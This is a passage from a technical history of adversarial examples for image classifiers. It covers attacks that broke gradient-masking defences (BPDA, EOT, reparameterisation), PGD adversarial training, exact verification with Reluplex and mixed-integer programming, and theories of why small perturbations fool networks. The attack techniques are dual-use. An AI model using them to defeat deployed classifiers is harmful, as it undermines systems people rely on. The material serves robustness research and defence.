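Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The stand-in, used to compute gradients, can be any differentiable function that resembles the original operation. The attacker still has to use the original operation to compute the network's output, because using the stand-in there too made the attack far weaker or useless against some defences.

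One of the defences they broke in this way, thermometer encoding, turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The encoding was meant to disrupt the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples, but it mainly disrupted the gradient.

Some defences make random choices each time they classify an image, which makes their gradients stochastic. A gradient computed from one set of choices may be inaccurate for the next. Attackers get around this by averaging the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). It works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients.

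One randomised defence resized each ImageNet picture to a random size and placed it at random within a black frame. Its inventors had said that an attack over many random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and got the wrong label they had chosen every time, even when they required the network to be wrong on ten out of ten tries. To defeat another defence, which randomly switched off units in the network, they only needed to average the gradient over ten random draws at each step.

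Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence repeatedly processes an image before classifying it, for example to remove any adversarial change. This is equivalent to running an extremely deep network, and the gradient can shrink towards zero or grow out of control when it is computed back through all the steps. Attackers avoid the problem by reparameterisation. They write the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the cleaning step leaves unchanged, and search over z, so they no longer have to differentiate the cleaning step.

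Defense-GAN replaces each digit with the closest one that a trained generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched the generator's own outputs and found adversarial examples for every digit, at a mean distance 1.46 times that for an undefended network. These images would have defeated a perfect version of the defence, but the real replacement step was imprecise and changed them enough to spoil the attack. They then went back to BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of the digits.

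The table compares the accuracy that remained under the defenders' attacks with the accuracy under the new ones:

| Defence | Dataset | Under the defenders' attacks | Under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding a picture from clean patches | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
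| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves an image towards more probable pixel values | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | over 95% | 55% |

Of the seven defences with masked gradients, Athalye and colleagues count six as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. One of the six was a detector that its inventors had not intended as a defence. It accepted 97% of high-confidence adversarial examples as natural, compared with 98% of real images, even though the attack did not target the detector.

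### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a researcher suspect masking:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack is stronger in principle, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images. With no limit, an attacker could replace the whole picture.
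- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

The inventors of thermometer encoding reported results that showed the second sign. With adversarial training, a classifier using the encoding was 80% accurate under their direct attack but 67% accurate on adversarial examples transferred from another network.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample in parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside a network and shows none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes with an L∞ budget of 4/255, one version raised accuracy under a standard iterative attack from 50.9%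 to 60.6%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made the network easier to fool. They recommend adding this attack to the checklist, but concede that even the longer list may miss some masked gradients.

### Training on the worst case

The two ICLR defences that did not mask their gradients both trained on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried this with the single sign step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began instead from a definition of the goal:

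minimise over the weights θ: the average, over training images x with labels y, of [ max over allowed changes δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

J is the loss for the correct label, and a change is allowed if its L∞ norm is at most ε. The inner maximum is an attack, a search for the allowed change to each image that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even on these changed images. If the worst-case loss for an image is close enough to zero, no allowed change can make the network misclassify it. But nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a network of practical size.

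Mądry and colleagues approximate the worst-case perturbation with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD is the iterative sign method of Kurakin and colleagues, but it starts from a random point within the budget instead of the original image. After each step, the projection clips every pixel value to within ε of its original. A stronger version restarts from several random points and keeps the most damaging result.

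With ε = 0.25 and a step size of 0.1, an attack on the two-pixel network that starts at (0.7, 0.5) changes only x2, because only x2 affects the margin there. x2 falls to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, then stops at 0.15, the lowest value the budget allows. An attack that starts at (0.4, 0.6) is on the other side of the diagonal, where both pixels affect the margin. Its first step reaches (0.35, 0.5), with x1 at its limit, and later steps lower x2 across the diagonal until the image reaches (0.35, 0.15). The two final images are far apart, but B leads by 0.1 in both.

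Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on trained networks from 100,000 random starting points around individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss will do much better than PGD, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks.

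This is weaker than a guarantee, although the paper sometimes uses that word. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that there could be a few isolated points with much higher loss, which a random search could easily miss. The conjecture also doesn't cover attacks that use information other than gradients. If a network masks its gradients, PGD may reach a similar loss from every starting point because it has failed every time.

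Adversarial training then replaces each training image with its PGD version and updates the weights as usual. Danskin's theorem justifies this step. If δ is the worst change for the current weights, adjusting the weights to lower the loss at x + δ also lowers the worst-case loss, provided the adjustment is small enough. The theorem requires a smooth loss and the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly here, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

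The attack used in training has to be strong. A CIFAR-10 network trained on single sign steps was 95.1% accurate against them but 0.0% against PGD. It had learned to recognise the narrow set of changes that one step produces. The network also has to be large enough. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label, although they could learn to classify ordinary images well.

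Mądry and colleagues reported these accuracies for their main networks:

| Test | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |

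Measured accuracy falls as the attack gets more steps and restarts, so even the lowest figures are only upper bounds on the true robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

The MNIST result partly reflects how simple the digits are. Mądry and colleagues found that the network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each of which compared single pixels with a threshold. Since most pixels in a digit are nearly black or nearly white, a threshold removes many changes of up to 0.3. When they built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD made it misclassify every test image. A threshold also makes the gradient zero for any pixel below it, so a failed gradient attack is weaker evidence of robustness for this network than for the CIFAR-10 one.

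### How far surviving an attack counts

Athalye and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 defence with the methods that had broken the others, and accuracy stayed at 47% with ε = 0.031, about the same budget of 8/255. They found no sign of masking, and noted that Mądry and colleagues had already tested for all five warning signs. The other defence that held, a variant of adversarial training, came with a much weaker claim, and its accuracy was about 15% at half that budget.

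Mądry and colleagues had also invited other researchers to attack their networks. According to the project page, *mnist challenge*, they released the weights of a previously secret MNIST network in October 2017, began ranking white-box attacks on it that November, and accepted submissions until May 2022.

The failed defences had also survived attacks, including some that their inventors had designed for them. Resisting known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will resist the next one, because an attacker needs only one method that works. For this reason, both studies recommend adaptive attacks, which researchers design after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it.

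The evidence for adversarial training was better, because outside experts with a record of breaking defences had tried to break it and failed. Their attacks also worked normally instead of stalling, and fooled the network on more than half the images. But the failed attempts could not prove that the other 47% of images had no adversarial examples within the budget. Exact verification provided stronger evidence by proving that adversarial training had increased the robust distance of a small network.

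Athalye and colleagues added that training on L∞ changes gives only limited protection against changes measured in other norms. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty published defences that later work found ineffective. Adversarial training has remained in use, although newer attacks have lowered many of its reported accuracies.

### The cost in computation and accuracy

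PGD training computes one gradient for each attack step and another to update the weights, so with seven steps it takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report that a CIFAR-10 network took 5,418 minutes to train this way, compared with 780 minutes for ordinary training. Earlier teams had used 53 and 128 graphics processors for adversarial training on ImageNet.

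Shafahi and colleagues reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by using each pass through the network both to update the weights and to improve the attack. They trained on each batch of images several times in a row so that the attack could get stronger. Training took 785 minutes and reached roughly 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as seven-step PGD training.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to the single sign step but started it from a random point. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, compared with about 80 hours for the original PGD training. Most of the time saved came from general improvements in training speed. With similar improvements, seven-step PGD training took 69 minutes and reached 50.7%, while the best single-step version in the same comparison took 12 minutes and reached 46.1%.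 The single-step method was also fragile, and its robust accuracy fell to zero when Wong and colleagues raised the step size from 10/255 to 16/255.

Faster training still lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In Shafahi and colleagues' comparison, seven-step PGD training lowered clean accuracy from 95.0% to 87.3% on CIFAR-10, and from 78.8% to 59.9% on CIFAR-100. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some loss may be unavoidable, and they prove it for an artificial task.

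Each example in this task belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the many weak features equals the class times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the class barely better than chance. But their average has a mean of 0.03 times the class and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class more than 99% of the time.

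An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift this average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes a classifier that relies on it wrong more than 99% of the time. The same change hardly affects the strong feature, whose value is 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

The theorem covers every possible classifier for this task. Misleading examples make up 5% of the total, so a classifier that is 99% accurate can get at most a fifth of them wrong. It must usually follow the weak features when they conflict with the strong one. By shifting the weak features, the attacker can make an ordinary example look exactly like a misleading example from the other class. The classifier will be right on at most a fifth of these altered examples, which limits its robust accuracy to 19%. More training data would not help, because the task itself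 puts accuracy and robustness in conflict.

Tsipras and colleagues assumed a task for which no classifier is both highly accurate and robust. Classifying natural photographs may not be such a task, because people seem to recognise many pictures accurately despite small changes. In the group's MNIST experiments, adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images when the training set was small, and reduced it only when the set was larger.

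## 2017–2018: exact verification and provably smallest adversarial examples

Adversarial training had withstood the attacks that broke other defences, but nobody could show that a better attack would fail too. A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either proves that no allowed change to a particular image alters its label or returns a change that does.

### What the attacks gave to verification

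Research on verifying neural networks began before the attacks of 2013. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) wanted to certify networks for industrial machinery, because networks without safety guarantees were confined to the least critical uses. Their example network had three hidden units and predicted one coordinate of a robot arm's position from its six joint angles. They replaced each unit's smooth curve with a row of boxes that enclosed it, so that a solver could compute a range certain to contain the output. If the solver found a violation that the real network didn't produce, the program made the boxes smaller and tried again. All the training positions lay within 0.35 metres of the centre of the workspace. The program found inputs for which the prediction exceeded 0.55 metres, and proved that the prediction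 never exceeded 0.575 metres.

Requiring a network's output to stay within limits makes sense when the network predicts a quantity. The blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016) objected that an engineer could just clip the output to the safe range, and that it was unclear what "safe" would mean for a classifier. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016). Ideally an image classifier would agree with human judgement, but nobody can write that down as a formal requirement. Adversarial examples suggested requiring only that the label stay the same throughout a small region around a given image, which a program can check.

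Huang and colleagues were responding directly to the attacks and warned of the danger to self-driving cars. Their tool, DLV, applies a finite set of changes to the image or to the values in a hidden layer, and checks whether any of them alters the label. In a demonstration with two inputs, it tried nine points on a grid around an image and found no change of label, although the region contained one. It found the change when it used a different set of points, chosen in the first hidden layer. The search is exhaustive only if the steps are so small that the label cannot change undetected between neighbouring points, and Huang and colleagues concede that finding such steps is impractical.

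Image files store brightness in whole levels, so in principle every possible change to an image can be checked. But if each pixel of an MNIST digit may move by up to two levels either way, there are up to 5^784 images to check, or about 10^548. DLV therefore varied only some of the values, such as 150 of the 21,632 in the first hidden layer of an MNIST network. This allowed it to run on an ImageNet network with 138 million weights, but it did not check every image within a given limit on the change.

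In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues avoided the grid and covered all real-valued inputs in a region. They focused mainly on a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and cited adversarial examples as evidence that networks can behave unexpectedly. Three of them then worked with Carlini, who had helped to develop the logit-difference attack. In the revised version of their 2017 paper, Carlini and colleagues say they used verification because attacks had repeatedly broken published defences, including the seven ICLR defences that had just failed. The survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) also cites Carlini and Wagner's results in arguing for verification. The field did not begin with these attacks, but they gave researchers a property to prove about classifiers and a reason to distrust tests.

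### How Reluplex works

Reluplex tries to find a violation of the property it is meant to prove. For the two-pixel network and the image (0.6, 0.4), it looks for numbers that satisfy all of these conditions:

- x1 is within ε of 0.6, and x2 is within ε of 0.4
- b1 = x1 + x2 and b2 = x1 − x2
- h1 = ReLU(b1) and h2 = ReLU(b2)
- h2 + 0.4 ≥ h1, so that B's logit is at least as large as A's

If such numbers exist, x1 and x2 are the pixels of an adversarial example (or of an image where the labels tie). If none exist, the network assigns label A to every image within the budget.

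All these conditions except the ReLUs are linear, so the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can handle them. Each ReLU is either active, with b ≥ 0 and h = b, or inactive, with b ≤ 0 and h = 0. Fixing the case of every ReLU makes the whole problem linear, but n ReLUs have 2^n combinations of cases, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs.

Reluplex delays choosing between the cases. It treats b and h as separate variables and temporarily allows h to differ from the ReLU of b, just as the simplex method allows variables to violate their limits during its search. It then repairs the violations one at a time. At ε = 0.25, a simplified run could start from the original image but set h2 to 0.6, which makes the labels tie. This violates the ReLU constraint, because b2 is only 0.2. Lowering x2 to its limit of 0.15 raises b2 to 0.45 and lowers h1 to 0.75, and setting h2 to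 0.45 repairs the violation. B now leads by 0.85 to 0.75, so (0.6, 0.15) is a counterexample, found without splitting any ReLU into cases.

After Reluplex has tried to repair the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem in two and examines each case. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable, which often shows that only one case of a ReLU is possible. Katz and colleagues found that once Reluplex had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the narrower ranges often settled all the others.

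The proof at ε = 0.15 shows both techniques. Here x1 lies between 0.45 and 0.75 and x2 between 0.25 and 0.55, so b1 is at least 0.7 and h1 is always active. Since b2 can be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.5, h2 needs both cases:

| Case for h2 | A's margin | Smallest margin | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, x1 ≥ x2 | 2·x2 − 0.4 | 0.1 | x2 = 0.25 |
| Inactive, x1 ≤ x2 | x1 + x2 − 0.4 | 0.5 | (0.45, 0.45) |

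A's margin is positive in both cases, so no change of up to 0.15 alters the label. The simpler argument in the first section couldn't prove this, because it allowed the margin to shrink by 4ε, or 0.6.

A series of such queries gives the robust distance. The verifier has found a proof at 0.15 and a counterexample at 0.25, so the next query tests the midpoint, 0.2. The labels can tie there, which counts as a violation, so 0.2 becomes the new upper limit. The verifier then finds proofs at the next two midpoints, 0.175 and 0.1875. After nine queries in all, the distance is known to lie between 0.1992 and 0.2, and further queries would converge on 0.2. The earlier proof had guaranteed only half of this distance, and the attack that stopped at 0.21 had come within 5% of it.

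### What the guarantee rests on

Katz and colleagues proved that their method is sound, meaning that its answers are correct, and complete, meaning that some sequence of its steps always leads to an answer. Splitting a ReLU after a fixed number of repairs ensures that the search ends. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, which would have made the program at least ten times slower, so the researchers used rounded numbers instead. The program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recomputed its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues say that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness.

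The risk is greater for proofs than for counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists has no such simple check. Katz and colleagues suggested that later versions could output a proof for a separate program to check.

The Reluplex paper tested the method on 45 prototype networks for the aircraft system, each with 300 ReLUs and five inputs. Reluplex answered each of eight simple queries in 2 to 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three of them within four hours. Harder properties took much longer. Proving one about distant, slow aircraft took about 110 hours in total for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input on which one network gave advice inconsistent with the table of correct actions that the network was meant to replace.

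Katz and colleagues also tested robustness around five arbitrary inputs to one of the aircraft networks. For one input, a proof took 6 seconds for an L∞ budget of 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1, because a larger region allows more ReLUs to switch between their two cases. They could also state a global property, that similar inputs always produce similar outputs, by running two copies of a network side by side. This doubled the number of ReLUs, and the proof was no longer limited to a small region, so they could prove the property only for small networks.

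### Why the worst case is hard

Deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method finds solutions quickly in every case, and such a method would also lead to fast solutions for many other hard problems.

Katz and colleagues argued this by turning logic puzzles into networks. In the problem 3-SAT, each clause lists three true-or-false variables, some of which may be negated, and a clause holds if at least one of its three entries is true. The question is whether any choice of values makes every clause hold. Let 1 stand for true, 0 for false, and 1 − x for the negation of x. For a clause with entries q1, q2 and q3, the network computes

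1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

which is 1 if any entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The sum over n clauses reaches n exactly when every clause holds. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

The argument had a gap, because inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. If every input is 0.5, the entries of each clause add up to 1.5, so the output reaches n even for a puzzle with no solution. Katz and colleagues added ReLUs to exclude such values, but Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that these ReLUs accept everything between 0 and 1. They repaired the proof by requiring

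ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ = 0

which is true only at 0 and 1.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the proof that solutions can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues had proposed checking a violating input by running the network on it, but they had not shown that such an input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. In the repaired proof, the proposed solution instead lists whether each ReLU is active or inactive, which leaves a linear problem that a computer can solve quickly.

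The problem is still hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The proof of this lets every input range from 0 to 1, which is an L∞ budget of 0.5 around a uniformly grey image. The worst case can therefore be hard even when verification considers only changes to one image. But if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, verification time grows only moderately with the size of the rest of the network. How long a particular verification takes thus depends heavily on how many ReLUs can be either active or inactive over the allowed inputs.

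### The smallest adversarial examples

Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex to find provably smallest adversarial examples, which let them test both Carlini and Wagner's attack and the adversarial training defence proposed by Mądry and colleagues. They expected to be able to verify only networks with a few hundred units, so they trained a small one on MNIST, with three layers of 24 units and about 20,000 weights. It classified 97% of digits correctly. They then trained a second version on adversarial examples.

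They picked ten test images arbitrarily and searched for the nearest adversarial example for each of the nine wrong labels, a total of 90 searches per network and norm. Each search started with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit equal to the distance of a Carlini–Wagner example. They then used Reluplex to halve the range repeatedly until it was narrower than 0.001. This gave the smallest distance for the chosen label to within 0.001, which is about 3% of a typical distance on the ordinary network.

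They measured changes in both L∞ and L1, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Reluplex had no built-in absolute value, but |x| equals ReLU(2x) − x, so they could express the L1 norm with one extra ReLU per pixel. This added 784 ReLUs to a network with fewer than 100, and the L1 searches usually took longer.

The table covers only the searches that finished:

| Network and norm | Searches finished | Mean Carlini–Wagner distance | Mean smallest distance | Average improvement |
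|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

In L∞, the attack's examples were therefore about 12% from optimal on average. Carlini and colleagues set aside the L1 result for the ordinary network because only six searches had finished.

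Some failures were larger than the average. In many cases the nearest example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack had found. For a handwritten 9 on the adversarially trained network, it was 21% to 47% closer, depending on the target. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent had initially moved away from the nearest example and ended in a worse local minimum. The attack did find the nearest example if it began with a small step towards it, but an attacker would have to know the example already to take that step. Random first steps didn't help much.

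To test the defence, Carlini and colleagues compared the 35 combinations of image and target for which the L∞ search had finished on both networks. Adversarial training raised the mean smallest distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. (They call this a 423% improvement, but the increase is about 323%.) In 7 of the 35 cases, the nearest adversarial example was closer after adversarial training, by 12.8% on average.

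Unlike a failed attack, the proved minimum guarantees that no future attack can find a closer adversarial example. If adversarial training had only masked the gradients, the Carlini–Wagner attack should have missed the nearest examples by much more on the trained network than on the ordinary one. It missed by 11% on the trained network and 12% on the ordinary one, which indicates that the decision boundaries had moved away from most of these images.

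### Which searches finished

The 35 shared cases are not a fair sample of the 90. On the ordinary network, the mean Carlini–Wagner distance was 0.042 for the searches that finished and 0.063 for all 90, so the mean must have been about 0.078 for those that ran out of time. Reluplex mostly finished where a small change was enough to fool the ordinary network, and these are the cases where adversarial training can help most.

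Only the attack produced a distance for all 90 cases. Its mean distance rose from 0.063 on the ordinary network to 0.219 on the adversarially trained one, a factor of about 3.5. These distances are only upper bounds, so they cannot prove the size of the gain, but they suggest that the 4.2-fold figure somewhat overstates the average. The timeouts are unlikely to account for the whole effect.

The 35 cases are also not independent, since they come from at most ten images. Carlini and colleagues found that when the attack did badly for one target, it often did badly for other targets of the same image. The averages weight every target equally, but an image's robust distance depends only on its nearest wrong label. The paper doesn't report how much that distance rose.

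Carlini and colleagues could not explain why so many more searches finished on the trained network. They had expected fewer to finish, because the starting distances were larger. They found no significant difference between the networks in how many ReLUs changed case between each original image and its adversarial example. But that count compares only two images, while a verifier has to handle every ReLU that could change case anywhere in the region. The networks could have differed in the number of such ReLUs without the test showing it.

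### From a small network to a large one

Carlini and colleagues knew that a proof for a network with 72 hidden units guarantees nothing about a larger one. They argued that the proof still justifies more confidence, because a defence that fails on a large dataset will probably also fail on a small one, where a verifier can expose the failure.

Earlier results give reasons to doubt this. Principal component analysis had detected adversarial examples on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, and Mądry and colleagues' larger MNIST network relied on pixel thresholds, a shortcut that isn't available for colour photographs. So although a proof on a small network can refute the claim that a defence only disables known attacks, it can't show how much the same training will increase the robust distance on photographs.

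Faster verifiers made it possible to test somewhat larger networks directly. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave each undecided ReLU a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If b lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, the conditions are

- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ b
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ b − l·(1 − a)

Setting a to 1 forces h to equal b, and setting it to 0 forces h to be 0. The solver first lets a take fractional values, which makes the problem linear and can only lower the smallest margin. In the small network at ε = 0.15, h2 has l = −0.1 and u = 0.5, and the smallest margin with fractions allowed is 0.05. Because this is positive, the solver doesn't need to check a = 0 and a = 1 separately.

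Katz and colleagues had tried a similar formulation with a commercial solver, using one very large constant in place of the limits l and u, but it solved only three of their eight queries. Tjeng and colleagues computed tight limits for each ReLU by considering only images within the budget. When they computed the limits over all possible images instead, the mean time per image on one MNIST network rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds. Their program found the smallest L∞ changes for MNIST digits 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

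The verifier was fast enough to give a definite answer for every image in the MNIST test set on some networks. One of these networks had 4,804 ReLUs and was trained with a method designed to make robustness easier to prove. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, the verifier found that 4.38% of the test images were either already misclassified or had an adversarial example, and it proved that the rest had none. Checking the whole test set took about 10 hours on eight processors.

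These exact figures also show how many adversarial examples a gradient attack misses. At a budget of 0.1, projected gradient descent gave an error rate of 4.11%, close to the exact figure. For a network of the same design trained for a budget of 0.4, it gave 39.22%, while the true rate was 48.98%. That network misclassified 26.13% of the digits without any attack, so the attack missed about 43% of the correctly classified images that had an adversarial example.

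Most of the missed images had a robust distance close to the budget. This helps reconcile the result with the 12% average gap that Carlini and colleagues had found, which they took as evidence that gradient attacks are close to the best possible. An attack that overshoots the smallest distance by 12% does well when measured by average distance, but at a fixed budget it fails on every image whose nearest adversarial example is only just within the budget.

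The number of ReLUs was a poor guide to how long a proof would take. Two networks had 4,804 ReLUs each, but verification averaged 136 seconds per image for the PGD-trained network and 3.5 seconds for the one trained to make proofs easier. Within the perturbation budget, about 546 ReLUs in the PGD-trained network could be either active or inactive, compared with 121 in the other. The verifier could not settle every image for the PGD-trained network within its 20-minute limit per image, so it could only place the true error rate between 4.21% and 7.21%.

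Finding the smallest change is even harder than checking a fixed budget, because the search isn't confined to a small region and far more ReLUs can be either active or inactive. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) could find the smallest L1 changes only for its smaller MNIST networks. At fixed budgets, Tjeng and colleagues checked networks as large as a CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 ReLUs. Their verifier ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images at a budget of 8/255, but that classifier misclassified 72.93% of the unaltered images.

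## 2018–2026: why small changes are enough

A verifier can establish how close the nearest adversarial example is, but not why. Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed the near-linearity of networks, but this did not explain some of the mistakes that different networks share. Later explanations are based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, patterns in the training data, and the way networks store what they have learned.

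### Rare errors that are close to almost everything

A good network classifies nearly every test image correctly, yet nearly every test image has a misclassified image close to it. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018, first titled *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied how both can be true. They trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on, with radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, a ReLU network made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved points only along their own sphere still found errors, at a mean distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

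The reason is that each coordinate of a random point on a unit sphere has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Whichever point is chosen as the pole, almost all of the surface is close to the equator. Suppose a network gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. Those errors are farthest from the other points, on average, if they form a single cap around a pole. But a cap with 1% of the surface begins only 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, so a typical point is about 0.10 away from it. For an error rate μ, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

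Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. To double the distance, the error rate would have to fall from 1% to about two in a million. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million weights, and all of them came close to this limit.

The argument applies only when the network makes some errors and the data is spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. The first condition can fail even on this dataset. With unlimited training data, a simple network that squares its hidden values learned a perfect boundary. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a near-perfect robust classifier that needs only a modest training set.

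Natural images don't meet the second condition. MNIST digits vary far more in some directions than in others, so errors can be rare and still far from most digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of digits at an average L2 distance of 6.59. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3, so geometry alone can't explain its fragility.

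Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a version for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Let U be the peak density of a class, compared with a density of 1 if the class were spread evenly over all possible images. If the classifier gives that class's label to at most half of all possible images, a random member of the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε with a probability of at least

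1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

With U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.97%. But a class with U = 1 would look like random noise. If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit varied uniformly over half its range, U would be 2^784, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 9.3, a third of the distance from an all-black to an all-white image. For L∞ budgets of 0.1 or less, it guarantees nothing even when U is 1.

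Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether having more pixels in itself makes images easier to attack. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones, and proved that the best achievable L2 distance then grows in proportion to the L2 norm of the digit. Enlargement therefore makes attacks no harder to resist in principle, although ordinary training produced more fragile networks. CIFAR-10 pictures have about as many values as digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, but CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this partly to the greater variety of the photographs. They call the question in their title "ill-posed", because the limit depends on the attacker and on an image distribution that nobody knows exactly.

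Other geometric arguments don't need evenly spread images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, start from images that occupy a thin, low-dimensional surface. A network can separate the classes correctly on that surface and still be wrong just off it, and many directions lead off it. (In the spheres experiment, the errors were on the surface itself.)

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies the geometry to random noise added to an image, because the distribution of the noise is known exactly. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value makes a network mislabel 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 picture. At least half of the copies must then be within an L2 distance of 0.23 of an error, although the noise itself has an L2 length of about 5.5. This helps explain adversarial examples,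 but not why the network mislabels noisy pictures that people can read. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably does not fully explain adversarial examples in real images.

### Patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks are fragile because they learn patterns that really predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker changes every image, within the budget, to lower that average as much as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. The weak features in Tsipras and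 colleagues' artificial task are non-robust in this sense, because together they predict the class well but a small change reverses them. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that appear to be mislabelled:

1. Choose a target label for each training image.
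2. Attack an ordinary network so that a small change to the image makes it give that label.
3. Store the altered image with the target label, as if the label were correct.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

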